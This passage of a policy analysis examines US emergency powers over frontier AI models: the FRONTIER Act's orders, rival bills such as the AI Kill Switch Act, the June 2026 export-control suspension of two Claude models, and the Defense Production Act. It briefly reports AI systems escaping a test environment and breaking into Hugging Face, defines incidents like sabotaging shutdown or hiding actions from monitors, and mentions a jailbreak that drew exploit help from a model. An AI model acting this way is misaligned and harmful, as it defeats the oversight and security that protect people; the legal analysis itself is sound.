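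Courts may not review, suspend or block the provisional order until there is a final one, except on constitutional claims. Northlake may therefore have to wait 45 days before it can bring an ordinary lawsuit. If the Secretary lets the provisional order lapse without issuing a final one, Northlake may never be able to bring one. Its model would have been off the market for six weeks, perhaps while a rival released its own, without any judge looking at the evidence. The blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation would require the government to go to court after 72 hours.

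The bill forbids a second provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different, but a second order would be as hard to challenge as the first. Another clause lets developers sue over restrictions that don't follow section 8. That clause seems to conflict with the ban on early review, and Northlake's lawyers would try to use it.

Once the Secretary issues a final order, Northlake can sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must move quickly and set a schedule within ten days, but the bill gives no deadline for its ruling. The order stays in force during the case unless the judge suspends it. The judge can do that only if the order is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful, a test that is lenient toward the government.

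A final order lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, by making a new finding on the facts at that time. Three full renewals after the slowest path would keep the model off the market for 405 days. Northlake can challenge each renewal in court. It can also ask the Secretary at any time to rescind the order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. The Secretary must rescind the order when Northlake has met the criteria written into it or when the danger has passed, but the Secretary again judges whether it has.

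### The exception for constitutional claims

Subsection (k)(7) preserves the courts' jurisdiction over one kind of lawsuit even during the provisional stage: "a claim that this section, or the structure or authority of the Secretary" violates the Constitution.

Northlake could therefore sue on the first day if it argued that Congress had delegated too much power, that 45 days without a judge denied it due process, or that section 8 was a prior restraint on speech. It couldn't use the exception to argue that the department had misread a test result.

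It is less clear whether the exception covers a complaint about the motive for a particular order. Northlake might say that the Secretary suspended its model to punish the company for criticizing the administration. That would be a constitutional complaint, but about an official's conduct, whereas the exception covers claims against the section itself and the Secretary's structure or authority. Northlake would probably rephrase it as a claim that section 8 is unconstitutional as applied to Northlake. A judge might well accept this, since the company would otherwise have no court to turn to for six weeks. The drafters could remove the doubt by adding the words "or an order under it".

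The exception also appears to override the rule that these cases be heard in Washington. Both are in the same subsection, and (k)(7) refers to "a court of the United States", so a Californian developer might be able to sue in California.

By postponing arguments about evidence, the bill encourages every developer that receives a provisional order to challenge the whole statute, because that is the only lawsuit it can clearly file immediately. If one of them won early, the government could lose the power during the emergency.

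### A power that starts before its evidence

Section 8 needs no regulations because its definitions are in the bill, and the power would exist from the day of enactment. However, the Secretary must consult the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security before issuing even a provisional order, and the bill creates that post, so it would have to be filled first. This need not take long, since the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and does not have to follow the advice.

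The rest of the bill takes longer to implement. The Under Secretary has 180 days to write rules, after public notice and comment, on developers' safety frameworks and licensing auditors. The channel for reporting critical safety incidents is due in the same period. Large developers, those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, have at least a year to publish their frameworks.

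The bill would license auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations, rather than AI models. The auditors would judge whether the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, were keeping catastrophic risk acceptably low. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary for a possible emergency order.

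That warning system would arrive late. A very large developer doesn't have to hire an auditor until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity for the work. Even if the rules came out on day 180 and an auditor got its license the same day, the duty wouldn't begin until day 545, and the auditor's first report could come up to six months later. For the first year and a half, the Secretary might have to rely on developers' reports about themselves and on the government's own testers.

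The bill's closest thing to a developer license is a registration duty. Starting a year after enactment, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has filed a statement identifying its owners and contacts and paid a fee. The Administrative Procedure Act counts a "registration" as a form of license. But the bill gives the Under Secretary no power to reject a statement because a model is dangerous, and the fine for not filing one is only $10,000 a day. The register would still help a future licensing office, which could add safety conditions to a system companies already used.

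The Under Secretary can change who falls under the Act, but only by raising the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending. This is hard to reconcile with the instruction to take account of better algorithms and hardware, since better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing, which is a reason to lower the threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall below the limit of 10^26, so even if it could help design a pathogen, the Secretary couldn't open a case against it until Congress amended the law. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft had the opposite fault, because its administrator could easily tighten the rules but could hardly loosen them.

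The bill improves on that draft in one respect, by counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, where the older text counted only the "final training run". But it has leftover errors of the same kind. Its threshold clause refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", although section 2 numbers its definitions. "Frontier model" is the twelfth definition and *l* is the twelfth letter, so someone evidently changed the letters to numbers and missed the references. A court could work out what Congress meant, but a developer's lawyers would exploit the error.

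### Who decides in the rival bills

Three other proposals give the decision to different people and set it off in different ways.

| Proposal | Who decides | What sets it off | What the government can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | a finding of imminent catastrophic risk | development, deployment or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft bill | a federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | a foreseeable, near-term risk of mass harm | release or use |
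| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | an incident that has already occurred | operation of a commercial system, in whole or part |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Congress, in the statute | a developer's plan to deploy a model above 10^26 operations | deployment by a developer that doesn't take part in testing |

Anthropic's draft has the same harm thresholds as the FRONTIER Act: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. According to Baker Botts, its list of causes is shorter: a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. The bigger difference is that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before stopping a model, while under the FRONTIER Act the model stops first and a judge may become involved six weeks later. Anthropic is one of the companies such a law would regulate,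 so it has an interest in keeping officials from using the power lightly. It also has a fair argument for requiring a judge's approval, because a judge has less to gain than a cabinet member from stopping a particular company.

Both texts would limit the use of other powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, no federal official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except through section 8. Older emergency statutes couldn't be used for that purpose unless they expressly referred to section 8. The government would give up a set of doubtful, dormant powers for one clear one, though officials might still use an older power if they gave a different reason, such as keeping technology away from a rival country. A standby licensing bill would also need to refer to section 8. Otherwise, developers could argue that the new licensing office had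 no authority to refuse a model for being too dangerous.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) gives the power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary can use it only after a "covered incident". One kind is unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage. Other kinds require no harm, such as an AI system sabotaging a lawful instruction to shut down or hiding an action from a monitoring mechanism.

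The developer has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary has five days to reply, and silence counts as a refusal. The developer can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, without waiting for a final version, so it would reach a court sooner than under the FRONTIER Act. But the order would last until the Secretary withdrew it or a court set it aside, and the Secretary would never have to justify it again with fresh evidence.

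The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would apply whether or not there is an emergency. According to Biometric Update, the Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up a testing program, and developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could deploy a covered model or publish its weights without taking part in the program. The minimum fine would be $1 million a day.

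The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the closest of the four to licensing, but a developer would comply by taking part in testing, even if the results were alarming. The Energy Secretary would have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, based on the test results and including licensing requirements. Hawley and Blumenthal treat testing as preparation for a possible licensing law, and their program would produce trained examiners and tested methods. If the deployment ban began before the program did, the law would in effect pause deployment.

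The bills also differ on how to keep their definitions current. One bill would require Homeland Security to revise its definitions by rule within 90 days and every year after that, and the revisions could broaden or narrow them. Another would let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. An agency can change a rule faster than Congress can pass a resolution, but after an election it can also extend the law to companies that Congress didn't intend to cover.

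### Acting too late

A trigger that requires a completed incident can come after the damage is done. The Kill Switch Act has a further gap because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* notes that the incident might not have triggered the proposed law because it occurred during an evaluation. One of the models was also unreleased, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others.

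The bill was introduced two days after OpenAI's disclosure but might not cover the event, and the date on its text suggests why. The version from Lieu's office carries a drafting stamp of July 13, eight days before the announcement. The stamp points to a small bill drafted in advance and introduced when the news made it timely, rather than the knee-jerk reaction to a single incident that critics in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026) suspected. Its sponsors moved quickly because they didn't stop to check the draft against the event, which left the gap.

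The revenue test may leave another gap. A company falls under the Act only if it earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Read literally, the test might exempt a model released in March until the following January, however dangerous it was, because the model had no earnings the year before. Homeland Security could correct this in its rules.

Outside of testing, however, the trigger is very sensitive. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any case where a covered system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. An AI agent that deleted some files on its own initiative might qualify. The Secretary would therefore have authority to act on faults that happen every week, though the order must be proportionate to the incident, which should prevent a shutdown over a trivial fault.

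The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, so it could apply to a case like the one at Hugging Face, but the size of the harm would be the difficulty. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed by the leading labs has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The Secretary wouldn't need past damage on that scale, but would have to show that a model that had broken into one company posed a material risk of a far worse attack. This would require good technical evidence, and early on officials would have few people to produce it.

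None of these orders can recall a model whose weights are already public. For open models, only a decision made before release can be effective, which is the main advantage of licensing or compulsory testing over an emergency power.

The FRONTIER Act also provides that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so the Secretary can decline to act on an alarming referral from an auditor. The bill requires reports to Congress about orders but not about referrals the Secretary turns down. Congress could easily add a requirement that the Secretary explain each refusal to the same four committees.

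### Political misuse

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Reason that the Kill Switch Act was "far more likely to be used in the wrong ways" than to stop a cyber intrusion in time. He also thought companies would meet the government's minimum and stop competing on safety, an objection that applies to most regulation. His objection about misuse is stronger against emergency orders than against general rules, because an order names one company, and the official who signs it knows whether that company has been friendly to the administration.

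The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) describes a clash between Anthropic and the Pentagon after the company questioned how the military was using its AI. An emergency order against a developer in such a dispute would look like retaliation even if the danger was real. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia holdings associated with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's family had influenced his decisions on chip exports. These suspicions come from political opponents, but a Secretary who stopped one developer's model and allowed another's would face similar ones.

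The FRONTIER Act includes some protection against abuse. Congress learns of every order within three days and receives a report on the use of the power at least twice a year. This could be a serious check when the opposing party controls the committees. The public learns less, because the Secretary must publish final orders but not provisional ones. A model could therefore be unavailable for six weeks without any official explanation.

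Anthropic's design, in which a judge rules before an order takes effect, protects developers best but is the slowest. A middle option between that and review after 45 days is to let a provisional order take effect at once and let the developer go to court within a week. Federal judges often rule on urgent requests within days. The government would keep nearly all the speed it needs in an emergency, and developers would have less reason to challenge the whole statute on the first day.

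### After the November elections

The midterm elections gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027, by Lau and colleagues' count. In one exit poll that Crowell & Moring cite, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. But any AI law will need Republican votes, because most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber.

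The FRONTIER Act came out of a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on June 4. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that the full draft would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split it up. Eleven of the pieces cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote on a combined bill in December. The act had five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and 11 in November, according to Crowell & Moring.

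The bill's June draft defined a large frontier developer by annual revenue of at least $500 million, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). Seven weeks later, the bill instead used the lower revenue figure and a spending test.

After the election Trahan began to rewrite the bill. The July text would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting. On November 19 she released an outline under which the bill would override only weaker state laws, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no bill text had followed. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The dispute is about state law and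 reporting, and the emergency orders may stay unchanged, but they can't pass until the rest of the bill does.

House Democrats elected Ted Lieu, the California Democrat behind the Kill Switch Act, as caucus chair on November 18. The post is their fourth-highest and puts him in a better position to advance the bill, which he wants passed before the current Congress ends on January 3. At the end of November, it was still in the Homeland Security Committee. Lieu is also drafting a separate bill on AI testing, auditing and disclosure, which could compete with Trahan's.

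Anthropic's text was still an early, private draft in early November, according to Baker Botts. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), has been pending longest. It dates from September 29, 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938*, a page on a bill-tracking site, lists no step after its referral to the Commerce Committee that day. A draft on Senator Marsha Blackburn's U.S. Senate website has a title on AI systems with a section called "Advanced artificial intelligence evaluation program" and another on the "obligation to participate". These headings match the Hawley-Blumenthal program closely enough to suggest that her staff reused it.

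Members of Congress have also proposed more ambitious bills, including the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new agency exists. Any of these bills that Congress hasn't passed by January 3 will expire. Their sponsors can reintroduce the same text the next day under new bill numbers, but the committees will have to start over.

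## The export-control order on two Claude models in June 2026

In June 2026, a month before the FRONTIER Act reached the House, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that, under a 2018 law, it needed a license before any foreigner could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours. The government could act without waiting for new legal authority, provided the 2018 law covered AI models. Officials then spent 18 days working out with Anthropic what would satisfy them.

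### From the executive order to the return of access

President Trump had first tried a voluntary approach. His executive order of June 2 told federal agencies to set up a framework for sharing new models with the government. Developers could give officials access up to 30 days before release and work with them to choose "trusted partners" for early use, according to S&P Global (2026).

Anthropic launched Mythos 5 and Fable 5 soon afterward. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) describes Fable 5 as a weaker version of Mythos that was briefly the most powerful model widely available to consumers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company spent weeks before the launch testing Fable's safeguards with the American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers.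 If so, it had already done much of what the executive order asked of developers.

An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said the administration turned to export controls after failing to get Anthropic to pause the release. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required Anthropic to get a license before exporting the models or giving any foreign person access to them, including its own foreign employees in the United States. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relays a Bloomberg report that the letter also threatened prosecution.

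The shutdown also interrupted safety work. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was still evaluating. Anthropic's foreign researchers lost access too, while the government wanted the company to fix a security problem.

On June 26, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent another letter saying he had determined that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to supply the model to the organizations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign employees. Semafor counted more than 100 American institutions on the list, including large companies and government agencies. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026),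 Lutnick based the decision on his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong users. The letter didn't mention Fable 5, so the weaker model stayed off the market.

The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and access returned on July 1, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). DW lists the terms from a letter that Reuters had seen. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Commerce's AI laboratory had tested Anthropic's new safety filter, according to the law firm Steptoe.

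A license normally comes with an inspection, conditions and a threat of revocation. In this case, the government got all three in return for withdrawing a license requirement. The conditions also covered models that Anthropic had not yet released.

### Disputed reasons

The dispute started when another company, reportedly Amazon, told officials it had found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put its consumer product ahead of safety. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's version, in which a tester had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

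Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to Steptoe, the jailbreak got Fable to point out security flaws and, in one case, to show how someone could exploit one. People who defend computer systems routinely look for flaws, but showing how to exploit one is closer to what officials feared. The government has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell how much help the model gave.

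Even full publication would not settle which test is right. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) distinguishes controlling a model because it adds to what an adversary can already do from controlling it because it has a dangerous ability at all. Anthropic relied on the first test when it said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things. The second test is easier to apply and lets a government act before a capability spreads, but it could cover nearly every frontier model. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable cyber abilities. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the government did not apply the second test consistently. It also never showed in public that Fable met the first.

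Some reports gave a different reason for the order, that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Hoefer warned that this account came from a single source and that Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. Semafor reported a related concern about partners with close ties to China, apparently including a South Korean telecommunications company. An export control was a natural choice if the main worry was China, but it addressed only part of the problem if the worry was a jailbreak that any American criminal could use.

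Critics also suspected retaliation. Anthropic was already in court with the Pentagon, which had labeled it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with Anthropic. Hostility toward the company may have made the letter harsher, but it doesn't explain the whole policy, because the Commerce Department settled within three weeks and by then the government had also persuaded OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, to limit a release.

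At a House hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, denied that a call from Amazon's chief executive had prompted the letter. He said the letter was based on the government's evaluation of the risks, and that another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was responsible for such assessments.

### How an is-informed letter works

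The Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which govern what American companies may send abroad. Normally the bureau publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check whether they need a license. The bureau can also use an "is-informed" letter to tell one company privately that the company now needs a license for a particular transaction. The requirement takes effect at once, without public notice or comment.

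According to Just Security, the bureau had used such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to certain Chinese customers. The letter to Anthropic differed in that it concerned an online service rather than physical goods, and covered all foreigners instead of specific buyers.

The government also needs less internal review to impose a license requirement than to grant a license. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but Kessler testified that they don't have to approve an is-informed letter. They had not formally reviewed the letter to Anthropic.

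Lutnick cited two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in section 4817(b)(1), lets the department temporarily control a technology that is emerging or foundational if national security depends on it. Under section 744.22(b) of the regulations, the bureau can require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

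The procedure for using the first ground is in dispute. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions in a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether his department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their view, section 4817 requires before the department can treat a model as an emerging technology. Kessler later answered that "is informed" letters need no interagency review. That fits section 744.22, which is about such letters, but it is less clear that his answer covers section 4817.

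### Is a model controlled technology?

Export law defines "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use another item. A model's weights fit this definition best, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy of the model. The Commerce Department's control list had an entry for weights, 4E091, created by the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it, but the entry stayed in the regulations until November 2026.

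Lutnick didn't use the control on model weights, and it would not have helped much. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, which stay on its servers, so the control would mainly have affected foreign employees who work with them directly.

The letter instead named the models themselves. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, believe this would be the first time Commerce had treated a model, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. They also noted that Lutnick did not identify any item that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, although the legal definition of technology requires one.

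Rozenshtein offered the government a better argument. An answer that helps someone build or operate a cyber weapon may itself be "information necessary" to develop or use a controlled item, so an AI company that sends such an answer abroad may be exporting technology. This argument seems sound for specific dangerous answers and would support an order to block them. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to argue that Anthropic's filters could not stop such answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that Lutnick did not mention individual answers, and that most of the answers he would have been controlling did not yet exist.

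### Is remote access an export?

When a user in Toronto types a question into Fable, the model runs on Anthropic's servers and sends back text. Commerce had long treated comparable cloud services as outside its export controls. In three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it concluded that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives neither technology nor source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June 2026.

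The rules for foreigners inside the United States lead to much the same result. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but the bureau explained in 2016 that merely potential access to the technology does not count as a release. The regulations also exclude object code (the form of a program that a computer runs) from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

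Commerce would likely reply that a rival can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model huge numbers of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this to its models. Harvard Law Review doubts the argument, because source code can also be reconstructed from object code, yet the regulations don't treat object code as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation may let a rival copy a model's abilities without recovering its weights. Anthropic's complaints would also be useful evidence for the government.

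The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would let Commerce control remote access to restricted technology, also weakens the government's position. The House passed it in January 2026, but it had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security had urged Congress to pass it. That request proves little on its own, because an agency may ask for a clearer statute even when it believes the old one is good enough. But together with the three opinions, it suggests that the bureau did not think it already had this power.

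The government faces another difficulty with Fable, because the export regulations exempt software that its maker has already distributed widely. If using Fable online counts as receiving it, Anthropic had arguably distributed it to hundreds of millions of people before the order. Otherwise, those users received no export. Mythos had fewer users, so the exemption would be harder to claim.

### A worldwide rule based on a list of countries

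Section 744.22 concerns the military-intelligence services of particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered Canadian programmers and British government testers. Mayer Brown's lawyers accepted that public reports gave some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but said it was unprecedented to require a license worldwide on that ground.

The best defense of the order is that a rule limited to Chinese and Russian users would have been easy to evade. An intelligence officer could open an account from Canada or use a company in South Korea as an intermediary, and Anthropic could not check nationality as people logged in. Section 4817 may also provide the breadth that section 744.22 lacks, because it covers technology essential to national security rather than a set of military users.

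This defense explains a worldwide restriction of a few days better than a longer one. Given time, Anthropic could have screened customers, and on June 26 the government accepted a list of approved organizations. An official had told Axios that the model needed to stay locked down only until the government had strengthened its own security, perhaps for a few weeks. A judge might have upheld a short emergency measure on that basis and still found that the law didn't allow Commerce to license AI services in general.

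Under the published rules, the challengers had the better argument about remote access. The Supreme Court's 2024 decision that courts should not defer to agencies' readings of unclear statutes would also have helped them. But judges are cautious about overruling the executive on national security, and Rozenshtein wrote three days after the order that its legal basis was at least plausible.

### A lawsuit that ended without a ruling

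On June 23, Legion LegalTech, a customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington to cancel the order and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada.

Legion argued that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line': The US government is being sued*. Legion also claimed that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic did not join the case. When reporters asked about the lawsuit, it repeated that it was grateful to the administration for working to resolve the matter.

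Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process" (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*). No court ruled on that question, so the government can make the same legal claim again.

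Legion sued 11 days after the order, and the government lifted the order a week later. A developer in Anthropic's position also has reason not to sue, because it is negotiating with the officials who can restore its product. Future orders may escape court review in the same way if they are lifted as quickly.

### What the government had and what it lacked

| Part of a licensing system | In June 2026 |
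|---|---|
| Power to stop a model | effective within hours |
| Standard for refusing or approving a model | none published |
| Application procedure | the ordinary one for export licenses, without criteria for AI models |
| Examiners | a federal testing center with agreements with the main laboratories |
| Hearing before the order | none publicly known |
| Appeal | no special procedure; a customer's lawsuit ended before a ruling |

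The government was strongest on testing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation already evaluated models before release and had studied what they could do with their safeguards removed, so officials could check Anthropic's new filter without first building a laboratory. But as Hoefer observed, no published standard linked a test result to a restriction. He also doubted whether the agencies could reliably judge how much a model adds to an adversary's options, which requires current knowledge of every rival model. Examining every frontier release is also a much larger job than checking one company's filter.

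Axios reported that Anthropic would have to apply for individually validated licenses. An exporter can usually argue that a buyer is harmless or that an item is less capable than officials think. But Anthropic had hundreds of millions of users, and there was no published level of safety for it to meet. Negotiated exemptions restored access, so the government did not have to decide what a successful application would require.

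Even Congress knew little about the order. Six days after it was issued, four House members were still asking what criteria would restore access, how long a decision would take and who would make it. They also asked whether Anthropic had been given the facts behind the order and a chance to fix the problem. Two of the four, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, became lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act five weeks later.

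In its statement of June 12, Anthropic supported letting the government block unsafe models through a fair and transparent process set out in statute, but complained that this order did not follow such a process. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for a similar power in an essay days earlier. The order is a useful test of a licensing power without the rest of a licensing law, because the company mostly agreed with the aim and still found the method arbitrary.

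The 18 days are also a poor guide to how fast a licensing office could work. The Commerce Secretary personally signed the letters, and his department negotiated every day with a single company that was losing business. If several developers were waiting for approval, they could not all expect that much attention. The talks also produced no rule that the next applicant could use.

### OpenAI and GPT-5.6

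OpenAI had two weeks to see what happened to Anthropic before it began a limited release of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the day of the partial exemption for Mythos. The government had requested the limited release, and OpenAI had already shown officials the model's capabilities and given them its partners' names. OpenAI called the release a "short-term step" toward wider access while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases".

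Officials cleared the broad launch within 12 days. They did not need an export order, because the earlier one had shown what could happen to a developer who refused.

Kessler came close to confirming this in July. Representative Ami Bera asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. OpenAI's cooperation therefore cannot show how well a purely voluntary system works.

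The staged release was much less disruptive for a developer than the export order, because GPT-5.6 reached some users immediately and nobody lost a product they were already using. In the months before its office is ready, a licensing law could likewise let developers supply a new model to approved partners while officials examine it. The law would need to define who qualifies as a partner and how long the restricted stage may last, or officials could favor some customers over others. Europeans had already complained about depending on decisions in Washington.

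### The same power after June

By December 2026, no second is-informed letter about an AI model had become public. The government doesn't normally publish these letters, so others may exist, but an order that shut down a widely used model would be hard to hide.

In November, Commerce extended its claim over remote access by regulating chips and the data centers that house them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the supply of advanced chips to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. A data center that already serves such customers must get a license within 90 days to continue serving them. The rule does not cover the use of a model like Fable.

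The chip rule has a somewhat firmer legal basis than the June order, because the chips are physical goods that someone has exported. Even so, WilmerHale's lawyers questioned whether Commerce could regulate everything the rule covers without the Remote Access Security Act. The rule also lets the bureau send new is-informed letters about particular items and destinations, so officials have kept the instrument they used in June alongside a public rule for chips.

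According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the November rule formally removed entry 4E091, and with it the control on model weights. Mayer Brown's lawyers had suggested that Commerce list dangerous models in a temporary category of the control list, with published technical limits. Such a listing would have turned an improvised order into something closer to standby law, though it would not have settled whether remote access is an export.

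The FRONTIER Act might not prevent a repeat either. It limits the use of older powers only for orders based on imminent catastrophic risk, and the June order was based on the danger of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

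## The Defense Production Act and emergency economic powers

Export law let the Commerce Department restrict Claude in June 2026 because foreigners were using it, but it gives a president little power over a company that trains a model in the United States and offers it only to Americans. Two older statutes might give him more. The Defense Production Act of 1950 grants powers over industry for national defense, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President control dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency.

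In July 2024, Bullock and colleagues ranked existing powers by their likely usefulness and put the Defense Production Act first, though they doubted that these powers could replace a licensing statute. Since then, a new president has revoked the main AI order based on the Act, Congress has let the Act lapse and then renewed it three times, and the Supreme Court has narrowed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

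### Collecting information from developers

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the President obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" when he considers it necessary for administering the Act. The Commerce Department exercises this power for him. Its Bureau of Industry and Security has mostly used it for one-off surveys of industries that matter to defense, and last surveyed the AI sector in 1994.

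In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 put the Defense Production Act to a new use. It required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report on their training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers look for ways to make a model do harm. The Commerce Department was requiring the reports by January 29, 2024, 91 days after the order, without a new law or a published rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Another president could restore the requirement just as quickly, provided the Act is in force at the time.

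Critics of the 2023 order argued that the Act exists to promote production, not to restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and colleagues found both arguments weak, because Section 705 doesn't require an emergency and safety testing is part of making a sophisticated product. The bureau's 2018 study of the supply chain for a military transport aircraft had devoted more than ten pages to companies' security spending. Bullock and colleagues took more seriously the objection that the order departed from how the power had been used. Earlier surveys recorded an industry at one moment, while the 2023 order required reports indefinitely. President George H.W. Bush had objected in 1992 even to ordinary peacetime surveys, which he thought intruded on people's businesses.

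A reporting duty also can't stop a release. Suppose Northlake, the hypothetical developer, reports that its new model can help someone design a pathogen. Section 705 would not prevent Northlake from releasing the model the same afternoon. If Northlake sent no report, the maximum fine would be $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

### Deciding who gets the chips

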